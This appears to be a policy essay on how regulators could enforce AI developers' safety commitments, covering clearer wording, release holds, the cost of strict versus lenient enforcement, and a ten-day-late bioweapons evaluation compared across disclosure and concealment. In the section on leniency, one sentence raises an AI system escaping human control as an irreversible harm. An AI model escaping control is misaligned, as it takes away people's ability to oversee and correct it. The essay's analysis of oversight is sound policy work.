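If people dispute whether a company broke a commitment, the commitment should be worded more clearly. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. For example, Anthropic wrote in its framework that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions on a model's abilities and safeguards. A clearer version would state which test results require the company to consult an expert.

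Safety commitments will always contain some ambiguity, which the regulator could interpret against the developer. Courts often do this with ambiguous insurance policies, because the insurer chose the words and could have made them clearer. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have relied on its own reading of the disputed requirement for GPT-5.3-Codex without asking the regulator first. The state would need enough technical staff to answer such questions within days.

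This rule might lead companies to put more of their promises in voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Courts may also hesitate to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule. To address this, the state could first order a company to correct a breach, and fine it only if it ignored the order. The state could also set minimum requirements that apply no matter what a company's own policy says. California's November recommendations would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies.

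### A step between a letter and a large fine

A regulator can hardly threaten a lawsuit over every late test. Homewood and colleagues suggest an alternative, in which a developer agrees in advance to postpone certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies in a few key areas. A regulator could also order such a delay, for instance by holding a release until the developer finishes an overdue test.

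Such an order would matter even to a very large company. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day. If a new model would add 5% to that, a ten-day hold would cost up to $27 million, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million in California. The hold would end when the developer fixed the problem, which would give it a reason to act quickly.

Homewood and colleagues warn that a company eager to proceed may make an inadequate repair. An outside reviewer should therefore confirm the repair before the hold ends. The regulator should use holds only for lapses that could affect whether the model is safe. For other lapses, such as a missing list of supported languages, it should publish a notice with a deadline.

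California's November recommendations include the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, which is too drastic a response to a late test. In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer. Officials could then withhold approval until a developer had completed its tests, but they would also have to review releases by developers that had done nothing wrong.

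### What strictness and leniency put at risk

Strict enforcement can produce more paperwork without more safety. Homewood and colleagues note that a review showing that a company knew about a possible harm and didn't respond properly may help prove negligence in court. Lawyers may therefore advise staff not to write down their doubts, which would deprive the company and the regulator of early warnings. Detailed rules can also become outdated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

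Large companies may also benefit from strict rules or influence what those rules require. A $1 million audit takes 0.2% of annual revenue from a developer that earns $500 million, but only 0.005% from one that earns $20 billion. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Public funding for smaller developers' audits would reduce their financial disadvantage, but not large companies' influence on the rules.

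The main danger of leniency is that even if a regulator is right to forgive most lapses, a single missed breach could cause irreversible harm. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes. Stelling and colleagues point out that this kind of learning may be impossible if an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control.

This is a strong reason to investigate and repair lapses in critical safeguards at once, but a weaker reason to fine companies that report them, because a fine may lead the next company to stay silent. The regulator should still impose a severe sanction for a deliberate or reckless failure to contain a dangerous model, even if the company reports it.

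### A test that finished ten days late

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to finish an evaluation for biological weapons risks within 30 days of giving staff access to a new model. It finishes on day 40, and the model passes. The developer might have reported the delay on day 31, explained that a specialist fell ill, set a new date and limited who could use the model in the meantime. Or it might have said nothing and recorded day 30 as the completion date.

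| Measure | Disclosed on day 31 | Concealed with a false date |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter treatment for disclosure | No fine if the developer meets the new date | In California, up to $1 million for the late test and, if a court finds the false date material, another $1 million |
| Running record | One lapse, found by the company | Two lapses, found by someone else |
| Random checks | Logs confirm the explanation | A sample of one record in ten has a 10% chance of including the test |
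| Outside audit | An auditor confirms the new completion date | A level 1 auditor would probably accept the false date; a level 2 auditor might catch it if the test was in the sample |
| Assessor on site | Checks that the developer really limited access | May notice the test still running on day 35 |
| Staff channel | Staff can correct a misleading explanation | An engineer who saw someone change the date can report it |
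| Clear wording | "Within 30 days" leaves little to dispute | If the framework said "promptly", the developer could claim to be on time without lying |
| Middle step | No wider use until the model passes | The next release waits until an auditor has rechecked the past year's test dates |

Each way of discovering the false date is unreliable, but together they could be effective. If the random sample had a 10% chance of exposing it, the assessor a 20% chance and the engineer a 30% chance, all independently, at least one would succeed about half the time. With a possible $2 million in fines, concealment would then cost the developer about $1 million on average, plus the cost of any delay to its next release, compared with perhaps $50,000 for reporting the delay.

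The regulator should respond to the disclosed delay without waiting for the test result, because on day 31 nobody knew whether the model would pass. If it had failed, staff would have spent ten extra days using a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, so the limit on access matters more than a fine.
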